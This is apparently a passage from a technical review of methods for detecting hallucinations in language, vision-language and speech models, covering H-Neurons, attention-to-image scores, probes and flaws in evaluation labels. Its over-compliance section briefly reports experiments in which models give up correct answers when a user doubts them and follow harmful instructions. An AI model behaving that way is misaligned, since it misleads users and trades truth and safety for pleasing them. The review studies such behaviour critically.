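Transfer was much worse across more varied tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) applied a similar method to five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Classifiers trained on TriviaQA scored from 0.510 on code to 0.634 on moral judgement.

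Several of these tasks have little to do with hallucination as most people understand it. For instance, the finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to spot security flaws. A model can fail at both without inventing a fact, so poor transfer to them is weak evidence about transfer to other factual questions. Some test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 examples.

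### Over-compliance

Gao and colleagues proposed that H-Neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one. To test the idea, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model did each of the following:

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
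- adopted false information from a supplied text
- gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it
- followed a harmful instruction

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The trend was steeper in the three smaller models, with an average slope of 3.0 compared with 2.4 in the larger ones. The increase was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, giving in to a doubting user first became more common and then less common.

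These results are evidence that the neurons influence behaviour beyond factual answers. However, the main experiment did not scale random neurons for comparison, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general. The researchers also concluded that scaling the neurons alone is not enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

A model fails the test with false information if it follows the text it is given, but a detector of contextual hallucinations treats following the text as correct. Suppressing H-Neurons could therefore make a model less likely to accept false claims but also less faithful to its sources, which is a problem for systems that answer from supplied documents.

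### Do H-Neurons come from pre-training?

Language models first learn to predict text (pre-training), and developers then train them further to follow instructions. To find out when H-Neurons appear, Gao and colleagues took classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models and applied them unchanged to the matching base models. The AUROC was above 0.5 (chance level) for all six models on all three question sets, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA. The H-Neurons' weights also changed less than average during instruction training.

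The base models therefore already contained the signal. The researchers suggest that H-Neurons arise because pre-training rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, but their experiments did not vary the training objective, so they cannot test this. Other internal features can persist in the same way. Du and colleagues found that a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements was very similar in base and chat models.

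### A replication on two Gemma models

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, with two changes that affect how to interpret the neurons. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so some may indicate a correct answer. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so their classifiers could score well partly by recognizing refusals.

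| Dataset | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection clearly replicates, although it is weak on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare different quantities. They report AUROC minus 0.5, while the original results are accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons.

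Both studies report results for classifiers trained on TriviaQA for the same model, which allows a fairer comparison. Accuracy in the replication, averaged over the two classes, was lower than in the original study on TriviaQA (71.2% against 76.9%) and NQ-Open (65.3% against 70.7%) but higher on BioASQ (78.1% against 71.0%).

Cavus and colleagues also tested each Gemma classifier on the other datasets. Some of these AUROCs differ from those above because they come from separate runs.

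| Training data | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every classifier did best on BioASQ, so errors there are probably easier to detect. The BioASQ classifier did poorly elsewhere, which suggests that it relies partly on something specific to BioASQ questions. The NQ-Open classifier's result on its own questions moved from 0.628 to 0.702 between runs, so small differences in this table mean little.

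### Are these the only neurons that would work?

A classifier can predict well from one set of neurons even if many other sets would work equally well. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions, and the best prediction needs their weights to add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0 have an L1 penalty of 2, and so do weights of 1 and 1, so a small chance variation in the data can determine which neuron keeps a nonzero weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

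Cavus and colleagues used five diagnostics to look for this and related problems. The first checks whether each selected neuron's contributions closely track those of a neuron outside the set. On Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron. The researchers did not report the same figure for random neurons. Close matches may be common with 348,160 neurons to search, but that would make it even harder to argue that the selected ones are special.

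The second diagnostic repeats the selection on resampled training data and compares the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of eight that share five neurons have a similarity of 5/11, or about 0.45. The average similarity was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Random sets would share almost no neurons, so the procedure finds a real pattern, but the list of neurons changes considerably with the sample.

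The third replaces the L1 penalty with L2 and checks whether the selected neurons still rank at the top. Only 10% did for TriviaQA, 25% for BioASQ and none for NQ-Open. One would expect this if the L1 penalty had picked single neurons from groups of similar ones.

The fourth is an intervention that uses random neurons from the same layers as a control. The fifth compares the neurons selected for different datasets and models. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three of Gemma's neurons for TriviaQA were also among MedGemma's for BioASQ. Such overlaps are far above chance, though the two models started from the same weights. One neuron in layer 16 recurred across both datasets and both models, but the researchers did not test suppressing it alone.

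### What happens when the neurons are suppressed

If H-Neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should make a model more accurate. In the replication, it made both models slightly less accurate.

| Condition | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons suppressed | 0.482 | 0.504 |

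Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, which shows only that suppression had an effect. On Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. The difference is about five questions out of 500, and the researchers give no margin of error for the random neurons. On MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing the selected ones did, and in the opposite direction.

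At most, the Gemma result suggests that the model makes some use of these neurons when it answers correctly. It does not support the idea that they produce errors. Some of the nine neurons may have had negative weights, which would make them signs of correct answers, so suppressing them could do harm.

The result does not rule out over-compliance either, because a refusal scores the same as a false answer. If suppression made Gemma more willing to say that it doesn't know, it would lose some correct guesses and get no credit for avoiding false ones. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would settle this.

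Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate directly in three models. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate by only 0.2 percentage points within a domain, which was not statistically significant.

### Predicting, influencing and locating an error

A detector only needs neurons that predict errors. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the classifier can use any of them, as long as they stay correlated on new data. They might not stay correlated on a new task, so an unstable selection of neurons is a reason to retest the detector there.

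Changing neurons can reduce errors only if those neurons influence the answer, and a neuron can predict errors accurately without doing so. Suppressing one neuron may also change little if others duplicate its effect. This redundancy could explain why zeroing the neurons did so little in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, although the neurons may also have no causal role.

To claim that hallucination is located in particular neurons, researchers would also have to show that suppressing similar neurons has less effect. Cavus and colleagues propose a suitable control, suppressing neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but did not run it.

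Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, selected neurons more carefully to study invented references. They combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples of the data, and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. For each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors, this left 30 to 224 of the 1.77 million neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

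Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered these shares to 59.9% and 15.3%. Unlike the result on Gemma, these changes are in the direction expected if the neurons contributed to the errors. But the test used only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references. The share of correct DOIs, the identification codes of papers, barely changed. The share of correct years fell from 48.5% to 46.5%, and the share of correct venues fell from 41.2% to 35.1%, about as far as with random neurons.

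## Checking attention to the image in vision-language models

When a vision-language model describes an image or answers questions about it, it sometimes mentions things the image doesn't show. These errors are contextual hallucinations with an image in place of a document. Researchers have therefore tried measuring how much attention the model gives to the image, as a visual counterpart to the lookback ratio.

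### How researchers label false objects

A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connecting network converts these into image tokens that the language model can process alongside text. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that much of this research uses, represents each image as 576 tokens. Its attention heads process image tokens the same way as text tokens, so the attention weights show how much attention goes to the image while the model writes a word.

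Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe an image in detail. The model correctly mentioned a bus and a car, but also people and a fire hydrant that weren't in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination.

Most studies label such errors using photographs from MS COCO, a dataset whose annotators marked objects in 80 common categories. A program called CHAIR searches each caption for words that name these objects and labels a word as hallucinated if the annotations don't include the object. It reports the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (two out of four in the bus example) and the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. CHAIR ignores context, so it can mistake the colour orange for the fruit.

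### The summed visual attention ratio

Jiang and colleagues proposed the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR. While the model produces an object's first token, they add up each head's attention α to all the image tokens. They then average over the H heads in a layer and sum over layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR} = \sum_{l=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in \text{image}}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

With 14 layers, the score can range from 0 to 14. It is 2.8 if the heads give the image 20% of their attention on average, and 1.4 if they give it 10%. A low score suggests a hallucination.

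SVAR had an AUROC of 0.74 on 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated objects from 2,000 images, about 0.09 higher than internal confidence. Internal confidence is an older score that applies the logit lens to the image tokens and takes the highest probability of the object's word at any token and layer. Jiang and colleagues chose SVAR's layers using the same images, which may have helped it a little.

They explain the result by dividing the middle layers into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the logit lens decodes image tokens into words that have little to do with the corresponding patches, so they infer that the object's token is gathering visual information the model can't yet interpret. In layers 19 to 26, the words match the patches, and the model uses the visual information to choose its next word. On this account, a hallucination starts when the object's token receives too little visual information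 in the first stage, or when different heads gather information from different objects.

Results from a trained detector give less support to this account. A small neural network trained on the separate ratios of all the heads reached an AUROC of 0.902 with layers 5 to 18, 0.896 with only the first five layers, and 0.843 with only the last five. The signal is therefore not specific to the layers where, on this account, the failure occurs.

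### Detectors that use more signals

Other detectors use more than the total attention to the image. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, describe an earlier detector, DHCP, that uses the whole pattern of attention between text and image, which differed consistently between hallucinated and faithful answers. Their own detector, FaithSCAN, combines three kinds of signal from a single run of the model:

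- the probability, entropy and hidden state of each answer token
- the vision encoder's vectors for the image patches
- the image tokens that the language model receives

FaithSCAN compresses each signal into 64 numbers, learns how much weight to give each, and outputs the probability of a hallucination. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly recent open model, its AUROC on three sets of questions about images was 0.739 (HalLoc-VQA), 0.829 (HaloQuest) and 0.695 (VQA v2). Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave 0.750, 0.631 and 0.777, so FaithSCAN was better only on HaloQuest, which includes many questions with false premises. The image signals alone were generally weak, and most of the detector's performance came from the answer tokens.

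FaithSCAN also transferred poorly. When Tong and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B ranged from 0.412 to 0.717.

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, trained a separate logistic regression on the output of each attention head and on the hidden states of each layer. They kept up to ten of these classifiers and trained another logistic regression to combine their scores. They tested the method on three models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives AUROCs, and the last column shows results for a plain probe on the single best layer.

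| Dataset and model | Heads only | Hidden states only | Both | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.845 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
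| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.801 |

Hidden states did better than heads in five of the six comparisons, and on CRAG-MM the plain probe nearly matched the best ensemble. Much of the probe's performance came from compressing the hidden states with principal component analysis before training. Without this step, its AUROC on CRAG-MM dropped by about 0.1 for each model, probably because the probe fitted accidental patterns in the few thousand labelled answers.

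### Other reasons for low attention to the image

An object can get a low SVAR even when the model has grounded it in the image, because total attention to the image tends to shrink as the caption grows, just as attention to a text passage does. If attention were spread evenly, LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would get 92% of it alongside 50 text tokens but only 74% alongside 200. False objects also tend to come later in captions, so the image would get less attention when the model generates them, even if it grounded every word equally well.

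*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compared attention to the image for real and false objects at the same position in a caption, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 images. It averaged attention to the 20 most attended image tokens in layers 5 to 18. At most positions, attention was at least as high for false objects as for real ones, but across all positions combined, it was higher for real objects. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend found within them.

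A small example shows how it happens. Suppose the scores at two positions are as follows.

| Objects | Early score | Late score | Share that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| False | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

False objects score higher at both positions but much lower overall, because most of them come late.

Repeated mentions have the opposite effect, making false objects look better grounded. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat real objects more often than false ones, which lowers the average attention for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and false objects largely disappeared.

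*See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens are attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention although they are unrelated to the word the model is writing. These tokens have extremely large activations in the same few dimensions of the hidden state as the beginning-of-text token, a well-known sink. SVAR counts attention to these sinks as attention to the image. Text sinks cause the same problem for the lookback ratio. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) criticizes summed attention for ignoring where in the image the attention goes, and proposes scores based on the local structure of the attention instead.

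### Controlled tests of the signal

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SVAR with a baseline that uses only an object's position in the caption. It uses 5,000 COCO images and scores only the first mention of each object. The models tested include Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which are much newer than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, all from 2023. The table gives AUROCs.

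| Model | SVAR | Position alone | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.786 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.832 | 0.748 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.762 | 0.722 | 0.698 |

On the LLaVA models, counting tokens works better than measuring attention. SVAR leads by 0.04 to 0.05 on the last three models, so it probably carries some information beyond position there.

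To test whether SVAR depends on position or only correlates with it, Chen and colleagues edited LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences and recomputed the scores. In a separate edit, they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but keeps the object at about the same position. By comparing the two edits, they attributed 93% of the change in SVAR after deletion to position. The figure was 98% for a detector that sums attention to earlier caption tokens, and 20% and 67% for two detectors that compare a word's hidden state with those of the image tokens.

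The next test replaced the image with a blank grey one and kept the original captions and labels. A detector that checks captions against the image should fail this test. Internal confidence and two measures of output probability fell to chance or below, but SVAR performed almost as well as before. This is strong evidence that SVAR was not checking LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions against the image. On some of the other models, detectors were sensitive to both position and the image.

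An object's position in a description predicts errors partly because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, difficult ones later. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or hardest-to-see objects first, false objects appeared much earlier and SVAR's performance fell to nearly chance. The effect varied across models, but a detector that depends on the usual order could fail when, for example, a model describes small obstacles to a blind user.

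Combining detectors showed which ones added information. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several scores and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would give about 0.23, the share of objects that were hallucinated. Position alone scored 0.51. Adding two more features, SVAR and attention to the caption, raised this to only 0.53. Also adding the two similarity scores, internal confidence and the output-probability measures raised it to 0.71.

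HaloProbe, the detector by Zohrabi and colleagues, treats position and repetition as separate evidence. One network estimates the chance f that an object is real, using about 4,100 inputs that are mostly the attention of individual heads. Its training data contains equal numbers of real and false objects at each position and repetition count, so it can't score well from those cues alone. A smaller network estimates the same chance g from position and repetition only. The detector combines them with Bayes' rule:

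$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If f is 0.4 and g is 0.9, as it might be for an early object, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. If g is 0.5, the probability is 0.4, the same as f.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe's AUROC was 0.935, compared with the 0.902 that Jiang and colleagues reported for their trained network on different images. When the researchers used HaloProbe to correct captions, position and repetition contributed more than the individual heads' attention did. With the full detector, 19.4% of the corrected captions still contained a false object, averaged over three ways of applying it. That share rose to 22.0% without the individual heads' attention and to 36.1% without position and repetition.

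### What the model attends to

The content of the attended patches may be more useful for detecting hallucinations than the amount of attention. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image about as much for hallucinated objects as for real ones in layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image peaked. But the logit lens gave different results when applied to the most attended patches. For a real suitcase, the patches produced word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated cell phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not produce a matching word.

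Wang and colleagues then masked the most attended patches and had the model write a new response. About two thirds of the false objects disappeared, such as a bowl apparently prompted by a round, ceramic-like area. The rest, such as a microwave suggested by the kitchen setting, remained, and the model's attention moved elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the first kind of error comes from uncertain visual evidence and the second from strong expectations based on context. Masking random patches would show how many objects disappear just because the model writes a different response.

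### Raising attention to the image

If weak attention causes hallucinations, strengthening it should reduce them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the attention scores s before the softmax in layers 5 to 18. For each image token i, they added a fraction of the average absolute score across heads:

$$s_i^{h} \leftarrow s_i^{h} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|s_i^{k}|$$

With α at about 0.5, this roughly halved the number of captions with false objects. Zohrabi and colleagues instead had GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged, without changing the model's attention. The table shows percentages before and after each method. F1 combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are real, with recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. The studies don't report recall, but one can estimate it from F1 by taking precision as 100% minus the share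 of false objects.

| Method and model | Captions with a false object | False share of objects | F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0 → 25.0 | 15.6 → 6.7 | 76.7 → 76.1 | 70 → 64 |
| More attention, Shikra-7B | 57.6 → 23.8 | 15.7 → 9.4 | 75.3 → 72.7 | 68 → 61 |
| Deleting objects, Qwen3-VL | 24.8 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 4.3 | 74.6 → 74.6 | 63 → 61 |
| Deleting objects, InternVL3.5 | 31.6 → 16.6 | 8.7 → 5.1 | 74.5 → 75.7 | 63 → 63 |

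LLaVA's F1 stays stable, but its recall falls by about six points. More attention to the image makes the model name fewer objects, both false and real. Deleting objects reduces recall less, although the models differ and the newer ones made fewer errors to begin with.

Attention interventions can also reduce fluency. When Zohrabi and colleagues applied one to LLaVA-1.5-7B, its captions became slightly longer but used fewer distinct tokens. The share of redundant word pairs rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. A repetitive caption has less room for new objects, including those mentioned late in the caption, which are most often false. The drop in false objects is therefore weak evidence that the model describes the image more faithfully.

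### Choosing when to intervene

Constant intervention can also spoil correct text. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, studied this problem in contrastive decoding, which compares the model's token scores z with the scores z′ it gives after someone distorts the image or prompt:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)z - \alpha z'$$

Suppose "hydrant" scores 3.2 with the real image and 3.0 with a distorted one, while "bus" scores 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 1, "hydrant" gets 3.4 and "bus" gets 5.0, so "bus" now ranks higher because its score depends more on the image.

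HALMES applies this correction only when a small network predicts that the model is about to name an object that isn't in the image. The network's inputs are the attention to the image, the prompt and earlier text, the balance of attention between text and image, and how widely attention spreads. Its AUROC was 0.913 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.905 on InternVL3.5-8B. In the text before a false object, attention to the image was lower than normal in early layers but higher in middle and deep ones. This contradicts the simple rule that low attention to the image means hallucination.

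Position in the response may also account for part of these scores. Hu and colleagues discarded every correct object that came after the first false one, so the remaining correct examples tend to come early. A baseline using only position would show how much the attention features add.

The timing of the correction seems to matter. HALMES applied the correction to about 70% of tokens, so the researchers compared it with correcting a random 70%. Averaged over five contrastive methods on 100 images, 32.4% of captions had a false object with HALMES, compared with 36.9% with random timing and 36.4% with constant correction. HALMES captions also covered more of the objects in the images (44.8%, against 40.8% with random timing).

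In a larger COCO test on Qwen3-VL-8B, four of the five methods, when applied constantly, produced more captions with false objects than ordinary sampling did. With HALMES, all five produced fewer. On AMBER, another benchmark, HALMES increased the hallucination rate for two of the five methods on this model.

### Attention to audio

Speech models also turn their input into tokens, and in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) measured how much of each head's attention to audio and generated text went to the audio. They trained a logistic regression on these shares to detect invented content in transcripts of European Parliament speeches. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.67 for Voxtral-3B and 0.56 for Qwen-2-Audio, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the average entropy of the model's predictions.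 On noisier telephone calls, it did no better than entropy for Voxtral and worse for Qwen (0.60 against 0.67). Adding measures of how attention spreads over the audio and moves through it did not make the detector work across tasks. When trained on transcription and tested on speech translation, it scored 0.08 for Voxtral and 0.15 for Qwen, where guessing gives about 0.05. The labels may partly explain this failure, because the researchers counted the 5% of translations with the lowest quality scores as hallucinations.

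## Comparing a detector with a plain probe

On LLaVA-1.5, an object's position in a caption predicted false objects slightly better than attention to the image did. Without that baseline, the attention score would have looked like good evidence that the model had neglected the image. Any claim that a mechanistic signal works better than a plain probe needs similar checks. A researcher could run a fair comparison in six steps:

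1. Have the model under test write the answers, and score the same answers with every detector.
2. Label each answer once, with a method that people have checked on a sample.
3. Split the data by question, so that parts of one answer never end up in both the training set and the test set.
4. Give every trained detector the same labelled examples, and try about as many settings for each one on separate validation data. The settings include the layer, the heads and the way of combining tokens.
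5. Include a plain probe, a token-probability score such as perplexity, and a trivial rule that uses only something like answer length or the type of task.
6. Report the AUROC for each task as well as for all tasks pooled, with a margin of error.

Skipping a step in the comparison can favour either the detector or the probe. Overlapping windows probably helped the probe against Lookback Lens, and combining all the tokens of an answer helped RAGLens against SAPLMA.

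### Scoring the same answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with EigenScore on three open models. The answers came from existing benchmarks, mostly in pairs of one true and one false answer to the same question. The probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, and EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.53.

EigenScore could not have done well in this test because it samples the model's own answers to a question and never uses the supplied one. The true and false answers therefore get the same score, apart from sampling noise. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch, not to a weakness of sampling. The design may also have inflated the probes' scores. They scored almost 1.00 on HaluEval, where they may only have been detecting GPT-3.5's writing.

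### Labels and answer length

Many studies of question answering label an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that run has c words, the answer n and the reference m, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

and an answer usually counts as correct if it scores at least 0.3.

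Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, show how this goes wrong. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reply has 12 words and the reference is "1813", so the score is 2 / 13, or 0.15, and the correct reply counts as a hallucination. Another model said that a television season had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". That answer scores 2 / 4, or 0.5, and counts as correct. When the reference is one word, the formula counts every answer of six or more words as a hallucination, even if the answer is correct.

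A detector that measures length will therefore look excellent on such labels. Janiak and colleagues tested several scores on Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, first with word-overlap labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Word overlap accepted only 7.8% of the answers, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Word-overlap labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
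|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from last place to first when the labels came from GPT-4o-mini instead of word overlap. The GPT-4o-mini labels are probably much closer to the truth. Three people judged 200 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so word overlap would do better on ordinary answers.

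Length still predicted errors under the better labels. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three question sets for Mistral, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variation in length scored 0.751 and EigenScore 0.747. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so much of its success may come from length.

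Some of this comes from refusals, which Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations. Llama declined 19% of the Natural Questions prompts in this setting, and refusals tend to be longer than short answers. But Mistral declined only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.729.

False answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer than true ones. That may help explain another of Aiersilan's results, in which the entropy of first-layer attention scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on HaluEval without any training. The first layer computes its attention weights before any head has combined information from different tokens, so the score is more likely to reflect wording or length than whether the passage supports the answer.

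### How pooling creates a good score

RAGTruth, the dataset used for many of the results on supplied documents, combines three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the task and labels every business description hallucinated and every other answer supported. On LLaMA-2-7B's answers, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP's token version and 0.746 for its chunk version.

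Their published precision figures imply 150 test answers per task, divided as follows.

| Task | Hallucinated | Supported | Rule's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Questions | 52 | 98 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 226 | 224 | | 0.712 |

The rule gives every answer within a task the same score, so it can't rank them. Pooling the tasks creates 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of a hallucinated and a supported answer. The rule ranks 123 × 197 = 24,231 of them correctly, because the hallucinated answer is a business description and the supported one isn't. It ranks 103 × 27 = 2,781 in the wrong order and ties on the other 23,612. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 36,037 / 50,624, or 0.712.

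The next table compares detectors on the same answers. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, is a second kind of plain probe.

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
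| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

ReDeEP does worse than logistic regression on all three tasks, and on business descriptions it ranks answers in the wrong order more often than in the right one. The pattern is similar on other models. For LLaMA-2-13B, ReDeEP scored 0.818 pooled but between 0.534 and 0.668 within tasks, and the task rule scored 0.809. For Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.753 pooled and between 0.508 and 0.597 within tasks.

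Pooling the data can also inflate a plain probe's score, because the probe can learn to recognize which task a prompt comes from. The business descriptions are the only task whose prompts contain structured data, and a logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states recognized those prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

SAE features gave no consistent gain over logistic regression, beating it only on questions. The comparison was slightly uneven because the SAEs covered only four middle layers, while logistic regression could use the best of all the layers. RAGLens did far better within the same three tasks, but its procedure worked about as well on raw hidden states when the classifier could use many of them, so SAE features probably don't explain its advantage.

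### Transfer to another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained each classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's RAGTruth answers and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Logistic regression scored 0.514, the random forest 0.503, the SAE classifier 0.485, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. Logistic regression scored 0.686 when trained on SQuAD itself, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. They also trained three classifiers on SQuAD and tested them on RAGTruth, and none scored above 0.500 on the pooled answers. When training and testing used different tasks within RAGTruth, scores ranged from 0.446 to 0.653.

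Some of this collapse may come from how the researchers calculated the AUROC. The SAE classifier's reported values match the average of two rates, the share of hallucinations it caught and the share of supported answers it cleared. The values for logistic regression and the random forest mostly fit the same calculation. Because this average uses only yes-or-no verdicts, it can hide a good ranking. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.8 and two supported ones score 0.7 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, so the true AUROC is 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four answers and the average is 0.5. The SAE classifier trained on SQuAD has a reported value of exactly 0.5 on every RAGTruth task because it flagged every answer.

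In those three rows, a shifted threshold therefore looks the same as a lost signal. SAPLMA and ReDeEP don't show the pattern, and they also scored close to chance on SQuAD, so at least part of the failure is real. The same flaw probably lowers logistic regression's within-task scores, which would make its lead over ReDeEP larger than the table shows.

Changing datasets also changed how hallucinations were labeled. People marked them in RAGTruth, while LLaMA-3-70B judged the SQuAD answers against a reference. A detector could rank the answers in both datasets sensibly and still score lower because the definition of an error differs between them.

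### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, follows most of the six steps. Every detector scores the same answers, with the same labels and the same training, validation and test split. The main experiments cover two Llama and two Qwen3 models. The table gives AUROCs for SAPLMA, perplexity and two mechanistic detectors. ICR Probe is a classifier whose inputs combine attention with each layer's changes to the hidden state.

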